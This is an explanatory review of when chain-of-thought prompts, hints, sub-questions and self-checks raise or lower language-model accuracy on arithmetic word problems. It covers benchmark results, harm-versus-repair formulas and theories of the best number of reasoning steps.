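# Overthinking in prompted reasoning: when hints, sub-questions and checks help a language model and when they hurt

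## What the prompts ask for and what overthinking means

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It answers hard questions correctly more often if it writes out some reasoning first. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that goes on longer than the question needs. Often this only wastes time, but sometimes the extra reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one.

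Much of the work on getting models to reason has focused on the prompt, the text a user gives the model. In a prompt, users can ask the model for hints, for smaller questions and their answers, or for a check of the result. They usually give the same instructions for every question, whether it takes one step or eight.

### Five prompts and two problems

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes two word problems that show the difference. In one, Linda puts 7 bottle caps in a box that already holds 7, and finding the new total takes a single addition. In the other, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Finding his profit takes four steps: calculating the rise in value ($120,000), the new value ($200,000), the total he spent ($130,000) and the profit ($70,000).

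A model that gets both right would write roughly this:

| Prompt | What it adds to the question | Bottle caps | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 14 | 70,000 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step." | There were 7 caps and Linda added 7, so 14. | The value rose by 120,000 to 200,000. Josh spent 130,000. The profit is 70,000. |
| Hint | "Write a hint for this problem, then solve it." | Hint: add the two numbers. 14. | Hint: the 150% applies to the purchase price. Then the four steps, and 70,000. |
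| Sub-question | "Ask and answer the smaller questions you need first." | How many at the start? 7. How many more? 7. So 14. | How much did the value rise? 120,000. What is the house worth now? 200,000. What did Josh spend? 130,000. So 70,000. |
| Checking | After a first answer: "Check this answer and correct any mistake." | 14 less 7 is 7, as it should be. 14. | 130,000 plus 70,000 is 200,000, the new value. 70,000. |

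The wordings in the first two rows come from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The other wordings are illustrations, since studies word these prompts in many ways.

Direct prompting asks for the answer without telling the model to reason first. A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved problems before the real question, and the model imitates their form. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples that include the reasoning. In one, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. If each example gives only the answer, such as 11, the prompt becomes a few-shot version of direct prompting.

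Zero-shot CoT runs the model twice. On the first run, the model writes its reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then feed the question and that reasoning back in, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and take the first number the model produces. The second prompt includes the reasoning whether or not it is sound.

A hint can come from the user or from the model, and it can be a fact, a plan or an earlier answer. In the house problem the hint helps, because "by 150%" leaves some doubt about 150% of what. A model that applies the figure to price and repairs together gets a profit of $195,000. A misleading hint would hurt as much as this one helps. In the bottle cap problem, the hint adds nothing to the question. Sub-questions behave in much the same way, and some methods use them much more extensively. The Socratic Questioning algorithm, for example, can break sub-questions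 into further sub-questions.

Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples, reason without any of these prompts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers usually train them. Developers first fine-tune the model on written-out solutions. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, and the training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. This produces long chains of reasoning and frequent self-checking, so a reasoning model already thinks step by step without being told to.

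### Why the model's own words matter

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ to a question q is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the model's own earlier words as well as on the question. Under direct prompting, the model has to begin its answer to the house problem from the question alone. With a chain of thought, it has already written "200,000" and "130,000" by the time it answers, so only one subtraction remains.

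The content of the written reasoning helps a model more than the extra length does. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with direct prompting.

The same dependence means that useless text can also affect the answer. Kojima and colleagues tried different opening sentences for the model's reply on MultiArith, a set of 600 short arithmetic problems. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 17.7% for direct prompting. A remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%, and "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1%, or about 28 fewer correct answers than direct prompting. These results come from one 2022 model and one run per sentence, so the small drop is weaker evidence than the lack of any gain.

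False statements do more damage than unnecessary ones. In another example, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of a scoop of white sugar, and the question is how much more brown sugar he uses. The model, told to think step by step, began by writing that the two amounts were the same. The rest of its reasoning followed logically from that error and led to an answer of 0, when one subtraction would have given the correct answer, 0.375.

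### The arithmetic benchmarks

Most of the early evidence on prompts comes from a few sets of word problems. Here they are in the usual order of difficulty, each with its number of test questions and a shortened example.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 508 | One or two | A $2 drink and 5 candy bars cost $27 together. What does one bar cost? ($5) |
| AddSub | 395 | One or two | A vase held 6 roses and now holds 16. How many did Mary add? (10) |
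| MultiArith | 600 | Two or more | A cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, and 9 students take one. How many are left? (40) |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | Often one | A pack of DVDs costs $76 before a $25 discount. What is the price? ($51) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Two to eight | The house problem ($70,000) |
| AQuA | 254 | Several, with algebra | Seen from an approaching car, the angle up to a tower's top grows from 45° to 60° in 10 minutes. How much longer to the tower? (About 13.7 minutes) |
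| MATH | 5,000 | Varies widely | How many different pairs can Tom choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles? (7) |

SingleOp, SingleEq, AddSub and MultiArith belong to a collection called MAWPS. SingleOp contains one-step problems, including the one about bottle caps. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions, and MATH contains problems from school competitions.

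SVAMP is hard to place in this order because there is evidence for calling it either hard or easy. Kojima and colleagues class it as needing multi-step reasoning, but the sample problem that Wei and colleagues give takes a single subtraction. Its questions vary the structure of simple problems, so the difficulty is more in the reading than in the arithmetic. When prompted directly, the model that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 got 58.8% of SVAMP right, against 17.7% of MultiArith.

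Current models are at or near the maximum score on these tests. Google's PaLM scored above 90% on SingleEq, AddSub and MultiArith in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 92.0% on GSM8K soon after. The review *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes today's specialised models as excelling at both GSM8K and MATH, and dates gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to 2025. Evaluators have therefore moved to other tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes its mathematics questions from harder competitions and expert-level tests rather than from GSM8K or MATH.

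In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than statistical noise. By their index, 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks show high or very high saturation. The ceiling can be below 100% because some questions are faulty. The 42% invalid-question rate that Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives for GSM8K probably covers only the 50 most suspicious questions, because the chart labels it "Precision@50", which normally means the share of those 50 that are faulty. That would be 21 questions out of the whole test. A model that scores near the ceiling can still make mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the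 time still failed on some elementary word problems.

The results that made step-by-step prompts famous came from models with a lot of room to improve. A model near the ceiling already answers nearly every question correctly, so a hint can help it only a little and could turn some of its many right answers into wrong ones.

### Redundant, harmful and misallocated reasoning

People use "overthinking" for several different faults. One is redundant overthinking, which makes a response longer without changing whether the answer is correct. A common example, also used in the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), is a model that writes out a full chain of reasoning for "What is 2 + 3?" before answering 5.

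Harmful overthinking replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Kojima and colleagues give a clear example from AddSub. Melanie already owns 4 video games and buys three more for $6.95, $7.90 and $7.73, and the question is how much she spent. The model added the prices one by one and got the correct total, $22.58. It then subtracted the 4 games Melanie already owned from the dollar total and answered $18.58.

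In general, telling redundant reasoning from harmful reasoning requires knowing what the model would have answered at each point. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) find this out for reasoning models by cutting a finished chain of reasoning at its line breaks. Before the first piece and after each one, they add a fixed phrase that forces an immediate answer. The earliest point where the forced answer is right marks how much reasoning the model needed. Everything after that point was redundant (they say "verbose") if the complete chain also ends in the right answer, and harmful if it ends in a wrong one.

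The procedure includes the answer the model would give before any reasoning. The brown-sugar answer would therefore count as harmful overthinking if the model, asked directly, would have said 0.375, even though its written reasoning never reached the right number. A model that wavers between options may also land on the right one by luck, and the procedure counts this as reaching the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet they found harmful overthinking more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This partly answers the objection, though the two sets of questions may differ in more than their format.

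Other definitions are based on length or returns. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) study models that can be switched between "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes. They first measure the extra text that thinking produces on questions the model already gets right without it. This measure captures redundancy but not harm. They then propose that overthinking starts once the benefit of continuing falls below a chosen threshold, ε. This definition covers both redundancy and harm, since a step that makes the answer worse has a negative benefit, but the point where overthinking starts depends on ε.

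Misallocated effort is a fault in how a model divides its reasoning among many questions, so detecting it requires comparing replies. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning models tend to write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and to reason too little about complex ones. For example, a model could write three pages about the bottle caps and two lines about the house without ever abandoning a right answer. The long reply would be redundant and the short one inadequate. Cutting every reply by half would make the short one worse.

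### What "easy" means

Nearly every claim about overthinking mentions easy problems, and the word has at least three meanings.

"Easy" can mean that a problem takes few steps. Wei and colleagues use the word this way when they call SingleOp the easiest part of MAWPS. But the number of steps can depend on the method. If Adam buys 2 boxes of one candy and 5 of another, with 4 pieces in each box, finding the total takes two steps if we add the boxes first (2 + 5 = 7, 7 × 4 = 28) and three if we count each candy separately (2 × 4 = 8, 5 × 4 = 20, 8 + 20 = 28).

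"Easy" can also mean that a particular model usually succeeds. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts a question as easy if the three strongest models in its reference group all answer it correctly. Caldarella and colleagues also define difficulty relative to the model, but measure it by the least reasoning the model needs to answer correctly. A problem that is easy in this sense for a 2026 model may have been hard for every model in 2022.

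Or it can mean easy for people. Zhang and colleagues treat as simple whatever a bright middle-school student could solve.

A problem that takes few steps and is easy for people can still be hard for a model. Reading an analog clock takes a step or two, and people in the test that Stanford HAI cites got it right 90.1% of the time. The best model got it right 50.1% of the time, in the same period in which another model won olympiad gold. A finding that extra reasoning hurts "on easy problems" could therefore be true of problems with few steps but false of problems the model nearly always gets right, or the reverse.

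## Two simple models of when extra steps help

Two simple mathematical models suggest that whether an added hint, sub-question or check helps depends on how hard the question is. The first counts the answers that an added step changes, and it applies to any kind of step. The second concerns how finely a language model should divide its work in the chain of thought.

### Spoiled answers and repaired answers

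Suppose a language model answers a set of questions, and then answers them again with an added step, such as a check. Let a be the share of answers that were right before the step. The harm rate, h, is the share of those right answers that become wrong. The repair rate, r, is the share of the wrong answers that become right. Accuracy after the step is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The change in accuracy is (1 − a)r − ah, so the step helps only if

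r/h > a/(1 − a)

Suppose an extra step spoils 2% of a model's right answers (h = 0.02) and repairs 20% of its wrong ones (r = 0.20). If the model had 950 of 1,000 questions right, the step spoils 19 answers and repairs 10, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%. If it had 500 right, the step spoils 10 and repairs 100, so accuracy rises from 50% to 59%. The results differ because the more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The step leaves accuracy unchanged when the initial accuracy is r/(r + h), which is 90.9% here.

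Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this formula for models that revise their own answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates how steeply the required ratio of repair rate to harm rate rises with accuracy. At 75% accuracy the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the harm rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. A step with a harm rate above about 5.3% cannot help a model that is 95% accurate, even if it repairs every wrong answer, because only 5% of the answers are wrong.

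Repeating the step does not avoid this. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + h) from any starting point. In the example, five rounds would bring 95% down to 92.1% and 50% up to 79.1%, and both would eventually settle at 90.9%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight models and eight datasets by asking the same questions repeatedly. It estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curves stayed close to the measured ones for five rounds. So constant rates can be a good approximation as long as the questions stay the same.

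Applying the formula to different questions is riskier. The formula always holds for a finished experiment, because h and r are calculated from that experiment's counts. But to use it to predict that a step will hurt on easy questions, we have to assume that h and r do not vary with difficulty, and the prediction is very sensitive to this assumption. At 95% accuracy with r = 0.20, the break-even harm rate is about 1%. If h were 2% over a whole benchmark but 0.5% on its easy questions, the step would raise accuracy on those questions from 95% to about 95.5%.

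The harm rate is probably lower on easy questions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose an added step only makes the model answer again from scratch. On a question the model gets right 99% of the time, this step spoils 1% of right answers and repairs 99% of wrong ones. On a question it gets right half the time, both rates are 50%. The harm rate is fifty times higher on the harder question, but the step doesn't change average accuracy on either question.

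Reitich tested the assumption with a step that works like a hint. A Mistral model solved generated arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2. The problems came in five levels of nesting. Rates estimated from two batches of problems predicted accuracy on a third to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of levels was the same. For sets of problems from a single level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points, so the rates must have varied with the level.

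The repair rate may also vary with the model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models repaired 27% and 29%. If that pattern is general, extra steps are even less useful to strong models than they would be with a constant r. On the materials-science questions of *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. The smaller loss on hard questions fits the formula, although self-correction did not help there either.

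Measuring the rates requires a record of each answer before and after the step. Reitich shows this with an experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. Based on these totals alone, it could have spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17 right answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that formatting can also cause errors. If the scoring program cannot find the answer in one of the two replies, it can record a repair or a harm where the reasoning did not change.

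### Many small steps or a few large ones

The harm-and-repair formula doesn't explain why more reasoning would spoil an answer. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, but with fewer steps, each one has to cover more of the problem and is harder to get right.

Here is a toy version of the trade-off, which is an illustration and not their formula. A problem has T operations, and the model splits it into N equal steps of T/N operations each. Each step carries a fixed risk of 0.02 that the model sets it up wrongly, plus a risk of 0.01 × (T/N)² that it miscalculates. Adding up the risks over N steps gives

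success = exp(−0.02N − 0.01T²/N)

| Steps (N) | T = 2 | T = 8 | T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to eight lowers success from 0.94 to 0.85 at T = 2 and raises it from 0.08 to 0.62 at T = 16. On the longer problems, success rises with the number of steps and then falls, the "inverted U" described in the literature on overthinking. On the shortest problem, success is already near its peak at one step, so almost any increase in steps lowers it.

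In the theory of Wu and colleagues, each step consists of a sub-question, such as "2 + 1 =", and its answer. The chance of writing the wrong sub-question, σ, grows with the length T of the whole problem. The chance of answering a sub-question wrongly, E, grows with the size of the step and shrinks with the model's capability M, the largest number of operations it can handle in one step. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so accuracy is

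A(N) = α[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]ᴺ

where α does not depend on N. In the simplest case σ = T/C and E = T/(NM), where C stands for the longest problem that training has prepared the model to handle. Wu and colleagues prove that accuracy then rises and falls with N, and that it peaks at

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the w that solves weʷ = x. With C = 100 and M = 10, the best number of steps is about 4.4 for a problem of 20 operations and 6.9 for one of 40. Doubling M halves both figures. The best number of steps therefore rises with the difficulty of the problem and falls with the capability of the model.

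The best step size also grows with the length of the problem, from about 4.5 operations to 5.8 in this example. The toy version doesn't show this effect because its set-up risk is the same for every problem. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, a longer problem makes every sub-question riskier to write, so it is better to write fewer, larger ones.

In the simplest case, splitting a problem into more steps does not change the expected number of calculation errors, which is N × T/(NM) = T/M. It helps only because some runs then contain two or more errors, so slightly more runs contain none. If T/M is 0.5, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and splitting can raise that to at most 61%, ignoring wrong sub-questions. The gain is large only when the problem is near or beyond the limit of what the model can do in one step.

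The proof also assumes that all steps are equally hard and that one mistake ruins the answer, so the theory has no repair rate. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways to divide up a task, but their formula leaves out the possibility that a step catches an earlier mistake. This omission matters most for long chains, whose predicted accuracy falls to zero. When Wu and colleagues relax the assumption about how errors grow, they still prove that very long chains fail, but they obtain only a lower limit on the best length.

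Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They treat answering as a choice among m options and argue that the error grows as m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent dimensions the input has. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones, and their errors add up. With d = 4, the error of each choice is proportional to √m, so splitting a choice among 10,000 answers into four successive choices among 10 reduces the total error from 100 units to about 12.6. But splitting a choice among 4 answers into two yes-or-no choices increases it from 2 units to about 2.8.

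In this account, reasoning helps with large tasks and hurts with small ones, where size is the number of possible answers rather than the number of steps. The best depth is (2/d) times the natural logarithm of the number of answers. Nadgir and colleagues consider their assumptions more general than those of Wu and colleagues, who have to specify how error grows with difficulty. The account is weakest in its claim that reasoning hurts with small tasks, because the sum of the errors is only an upper limit on how often the chain goes wrong, and a higher upper limit does not prove that the chain does worse.

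### Experiments with small models

To test their theory, Wu and colleagues needed to control the length of a chain of thought. They trained small models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, only on addition. The problems are nested sums, such as 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), in which only the last digit of each result is kept. Doing one addition at a time takes four steps: 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0 and 5 + 0 = 5. Doing two at a time takes two steps. A marker after the problem sets the number of additions per step. The training problems had 12 to 80 additions, and their solutions had 1 to 12 additions per step.

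Accuracy followed an inverted U. In a model with 6 layers (the successive stages of processing in the network) the curve appeared on problems of 16, 24 and 32 additions, and the peak moved towards longer chains as the problems grew. A 9-layer model showed the same shape on problems of 48 to 64 additions. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues give the best number of steps for each combination of model and problem:

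| Additions | 5 layers | 6 layers | 7 layers | 8 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 48 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 60 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Longer problems generally need more steps, and larger models generally need fewer. The small exceptions, such as the rise from 4 steps for the 7-layer model to 5 for the 8-layer model at 24 additions, are probably noise, since Wu and colleagues tested only 100 questions per setting.

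The lengths of the solutions in the training data mattered too. A 6-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length did better than a 9-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths, when both were free to choose their own number of steps in the test. A model can learn from its examples to use chains of the wrong length, even when it is large enough to do better.

Wu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned five chain lengths in equal shares, using problems with 24 additions. Its accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The model used 5-step chains increasingly often as training went on. Wu and colleagues explain this by comparing the lengths to slot machines with fixed odds. If training rewards only right answers, the model should end up favouring the length that most often produces them.

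The drop to 68% is far too large to be noise, but the differences between 5, 6 and 8 steps could be. Five steps was also the shortest of the five lengths, so the result doesn't show whether the move was towards the best length or the shortest one.

### What carries over to large models

Chains sometimes shorten during reinforcement learning in larger models as well. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, and its chains became shorter on average as its accuracy improved. DeepSeek's chains became longer during training, as *Stands to Reason* (2025) notes. The slot-machine argument is compatible with both results, because a model whose chains start out too short should lengthen them.

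*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes the reasoning length that models settle on to a balance between underfitting and overfitting, rather than to errors that accumulate over steps. In its experiments, that length increased with difficulty, from GSM8K up through the five levels of MATH, and was shorter for more capable models. Wu and colleagues predict the same pattern, so finding it in a large model does not show which mechanism is at work.

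Experiments on large models also provide some evidence for the inverted U. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varying length for each question in a set of hard MATH questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was most accurate at about 14 steps and the largest at 4. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compares longer and shorter replies to the same question. One model's accuracy rose with length and then fell, while another did best on MATH with its shortest replies. Nadgir and colleagues varied the prompts and also found the lowest error at middling lengths, but they say this does not definitively prove that a best length exists.

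*Stands to Reason* found no consistent link between reply length and accuracy when models detected idioms. Part of its analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in accuracy with length, so it could have missed an inverted U. But right and wrong replies also had similar length distributions, which is evidence against a strong effect on that task.

Comparing a model's freely written replies doesn't show whether long chains cause errors, because a model may write more when it is already having trouble. The addition experiments avoid this ambiguity, since the marker sets the step size while the model and the problem stay the same. They are good evidence that dividing the same work into too many steps can itself cause mistakes.

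They are much weaker evidence about prompts on easy questions. The shortest problems Wu and colleagues tested had 12 additions, while the bottle cap problem has only one. Unlike the marker, a hint or a check on such a problem adds text without making any step smaller, because one addition leaves nothing to divide. According to the theory, that text adds risk without any benefit.

How much extra steps reduce accuracy depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, an accuracy of 68% over 24 steps means an error rate of about 1.6% per step. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model would still be right about 98% of the time after 24 steps. The same curve could therefore describe a serious loss of accuracy in a small model and a barely measurable one in a large model.

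## Comparing easy and hard arithmetic benchmarks

The most direct way to test whether extra reasoning hurts on easy problems is to try the same prompt on an easy benchmark and a hard one. The two papers that made step-by-step prompts popular in 2022 both did this and reported very large gains on the harder sets and small gains or losses on the easiest ones. The gains are clear, but the losses on AddSub, the easy set where they recur most, amount to ten questions or fewer out of 395.

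### Worked examples on four sets of problems

Wei and colleagues compared few-shot direct prompting with few-shot CoT on the four parts of MAWPS, using the same eight worked examples throughout. For their five strongest models, the table gives accuracy in percent with direct prompting and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when the examples include the reasoning. (The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

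| Model | SingleOp | SingleEq | AddSub | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 (+3.0) | 48.8 (+9.9) | 43.0 (+8.9) | 7.6 (+37.3) |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 (−2.3) | 77.2 (+6.3) | 74.7 (+3.5) | 7.3 (+66.4) |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 (−2.1) | 82.7 (+3.9) | 83.3 (−2.0) | 33.8 (+57.9) |
| Codex | 93.1 (−1.3) | 86.8 (+6.3) | 90.9 (−1.8) | 44.0 (+52.2) |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 (0.0) | 86.5 (+5.8) | 93.9 (−2.0) | 42.2 (+52.5) |

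On MultiArith the models gained between 37 and 66 points. On SingleOp, where every problem takes one step, results ranged from a 2.3-point loss to a 3.0-point gain. Wei and colleagues conclude that gains are minimal on one- and two-step problems that large models already solve well.

On AddSub, the three best models all got slightly worse. Out of 395 questions, GPT-3 answered 8 fewer correctly, Codex 7 fewer and PaLM 540B 8 fewer. If we pool their results as though each model had answered different questions, accuracy falls from 89.4% to 87.4%. With that many questions, chance in which ones were chosen for the benchmark could easily produce a difference of 2.6 points in either direction. The models actually answered the same questions after reading the same examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

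The SingleEq results make it hard to explain the AddSub losses by easiness. Both sets consist of one- and two-step problems, and GPT-3 started from nearly the same accuracy on each (82.7% on SingleEq and 83.3% on AddSub). Yet the reasoning raised its score on SingleEq by 3.9 points and lowered it on AddSub by 2.0. Neither the number of steps nor the room for improvement can explain that difference. The kind of arithmetic might explain it, since AddSub consists of additions and subtractions, while SingleEq includes problems such as the one about the candy bars, where the model has to subtract and then divide.

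These totals also leave the harm rate uncertain. PaLM 540B's correct answers on AddSub fell from 371 to 363, which is consistent with any harm rate between 2.2% and 8.6%.

Small models make prompted reasoning look more harmful on easy problems than it is. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 13.5% to 3.9% on SingleOp when it had to reason before answering, but only from 4.5% to 2.8% on MultiArith. The drop was larger on SingleOp, the easier set, because the model's accuracy there was higher to begin with. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often repeated themselves or never reached a readable answer. Their lower scores therefore come from a failure to reason at all and have little to do with reasoning for too long.

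A less famous experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closer to testing overthinking. They shortened the eight worked examples from several short sentences to one or two lines of arithmetic, and tested both versions on LaMDA 137B. They also tried examples that gave only an equation before the answer. ASDiv is another collection of mostly short word problems.

| Examples show | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | GSM8K |
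|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 6.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | 5.4 |
| Concise reasoning | 38.7 | 48.0 | 59.6 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 14.3 |

The concise examples did slightly better on the three easier sets and worse on GSM8K. We would expect this if the best length rises with difficulty. On SVAMP and ASDiv, an equation alone brought most of the benefit, while on GSM8K it brought none. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too complicated to translate directly into an equation.

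The concise style's advantage on easier problems is only 1.4 to 2.0 points. When another co-author wrote the examples in an ordinary style, LaMDA scored 60.1% on MAWPS, higher than with the concise examples. So the difference may come from who wrote the examples as much as from their length. On all four sets, both styles of reasoning scored higher than giving the answer alone.

### "Let's think step by step"

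Kojima and colleagues tested zero-shot CoT twice on each benchmark, using a different phrase each time to prompt for the final answer. One phrase specified the format, as in "the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the other was "The answer is". The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Direct → CoT, format phrase | Change | Direct → CoT, "The answer is" | Change |
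|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 74.6 → 78.0 | +3.4 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 0.0 |
| AddSub | 72.2 → 69.6 | −2.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 | −2.3 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 → 62.1 | +3.3 | 58.7 → 63.7 | +5.0 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 → 79.3 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 → 40.5 | +28.0 |
| AQuA | 22.4 → 33.5 | +11.1 | 22.4 → 31.9 | +9.5 |

The instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy on only one of the six benchmarks, AddSub, where it fell from 72.2% (285 right answers) to 69.6% (275). If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, so the 2.6-point drop is well within it.

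Both scores come from the same questions, so comparing the answers one by one could be more informative than comparing totals. A net loss of 10 correct answers would be hard to attribute to chance if the instruction made 15 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, but unremarkable if those numbers were 40 and 30. The published totals fit either case. However, the model had 110 wrong answers, and it would be surprising if a completely new attempt corrected only five of them.

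The choice of format phrase affected accuracy more than the instruction to reason did. Under direct prompting, replacing the format phrase with "The answer is" raised AddSub accuracy from 72.2% to 77.0%, a bigger change than the one people might attribute to overthinking. On SingleEq, the instruction to reason raised accuracy by 3.4 points with one phrase and not at all with the other. Kojima and colleagues call the results on these two sets "on-par", which seems fair.

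They did see harmful overthinking on AddSub, as in the problem about video games, but they report it as a tendency only on MultiArith. In a random selection of MultiArith replies, they found that the model tended to continue with unnecessary steps after reaching the right answer, and then change it to a wrong one. The instruction still gained 61 points on this benchmark, so harmful overthinking can evidently be common among the remaining errors even when a prompt greatly improves results overall.

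Worked examples may prevent some of this, because they show the model where to stop. With eight examples, the same model reached 93.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% for the instruction alone. Its errors were also different, and tended to occur when a step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4. We can't say how much of the 14-point difference comes from stopping in time, because with the instruction alone the model also sometimes rephrased the question and never started reasoning.

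### Hint of Thought

The next prompts asked for more than step-by-step reasoning. The prompt in *Hint of Thought prompting* (Lei and Deng, 2023) gives the question, then the word "Hints", then three instructions. The model must first split the question into five sub-questions, then answer them in pseudocode and calculate the result, and finally give the answer in a set format, such as a numeral. Pseudocode is text laid out like a computer program but meant for reading, such as "new_cost = original_cost - discount".

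The model goes through all of this even when the problem takes one step. For the DVDs that cost $76 before a $25 discount, it announced five sub-questions and wrote four:

- What is the original cost of a pack? ($76)
- What is the discount? ($25)
- What is the cost after the discount? ($51)
- How much do you have to pay? ($51)

The model then rewrote the subtraction as pseudocode and gave the right answer. Everything except the single subtraction was redundant overthinking, and the last sub-question only repeated the one before it.

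In another case the additions led the model to a wrong answer. An oil pipe leaks 2,475 gallons before engineers start to repair it and 6,206 gallons in total, and the question is how much leaked during the repair. One subtraction gives the answer, 3,731. The model calculated this number but labelled it as the oil that leaked after the repair. Its sub-questions called for another step, so it subtracted again and got −1,256 gallons. Its check flagged the negative amount as impossible, and it reversed the subtraction and answered 1,256. This corrected the sign but not the wrong label that had caused the error. The problem comes from GSM8K, so a "hard" benchmark can contain one-step questions.

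Lei and Deng report that accuracy on AddSub rose from 74.7% to 87.3%, or about 50 more right answers, even though these examples might lead us to expect a loss. They also report gains from 63.7% to 76.9% on SVAMP, from 31.9% to 46.4% on AQuA and from 40.5% to 70.7% on GSM8K. Taken at face value, the AddSub result is good evidence that elaborate prompts do not generally lower accuracy on easy problems.

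But the comparison mixes two models. Kojima and colleagues obtained all four starting figures from text-davinci-002 with "The answer is". Lei and Deng say they reused these figures as baselines and ran their own prompt on GPT-3.5-turbo, a later chat model. They note that both models belong to the GPT-3.5 family, but the two aren't interchangeable. The 12.6 points on AddSub combine the effects of the prompt and the change of model, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

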